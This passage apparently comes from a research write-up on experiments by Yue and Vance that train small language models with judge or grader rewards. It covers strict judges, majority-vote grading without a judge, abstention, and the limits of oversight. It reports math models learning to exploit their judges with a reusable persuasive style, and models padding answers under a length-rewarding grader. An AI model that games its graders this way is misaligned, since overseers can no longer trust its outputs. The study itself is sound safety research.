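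These results help explain why the math models did learn to exploit their judges on new problems. A model can reuse a persuasive style on many questions, while a wrong date is useful for only one. When Yue and Vance used a grader that rewarded long answers, the model also gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

### Training without a judge

The last row of the table comes from a grader with no outside knowledge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Training with this grader scored 0.2 points below training with the answer key, on average across two models and three sets of questions.

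The method failed where a model was consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, answers that 20 to 25 of Qwen's 32 samples agreed on were right only 47% of the time, and the model trained this way scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 samples to agree fixed this, but a developer needs some correct labels to know that the rule must be stricter. Although majority votes can teach a model when to abstain, an overseer cannot use them to detect a false answer that the model always gives.

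The strict judges could often answer the questions on which they rejected correct answers. On TriviaQA, the Qwen judge could answer 67% to 81% of such questions. The experiments therefore show the effects of strictness more clearly than the effects of missing knowledge. None of the judges was much weaker than its student, so the experiments did not test whether a weak overseer's ignorance of a whole subject would spread in the same way.

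The main students had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, the answers were a few words long, and the training kept the students close to their original behavior. The doubts spread less in smaller students. The option to abstain also matters, because the students could earn reward by abstaining instead of giving answers the judges doubted. Yue and Vance looked for a similar effect in longer answers to open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections were not concentrated on particular kinds of request, so they trained no models on that task.
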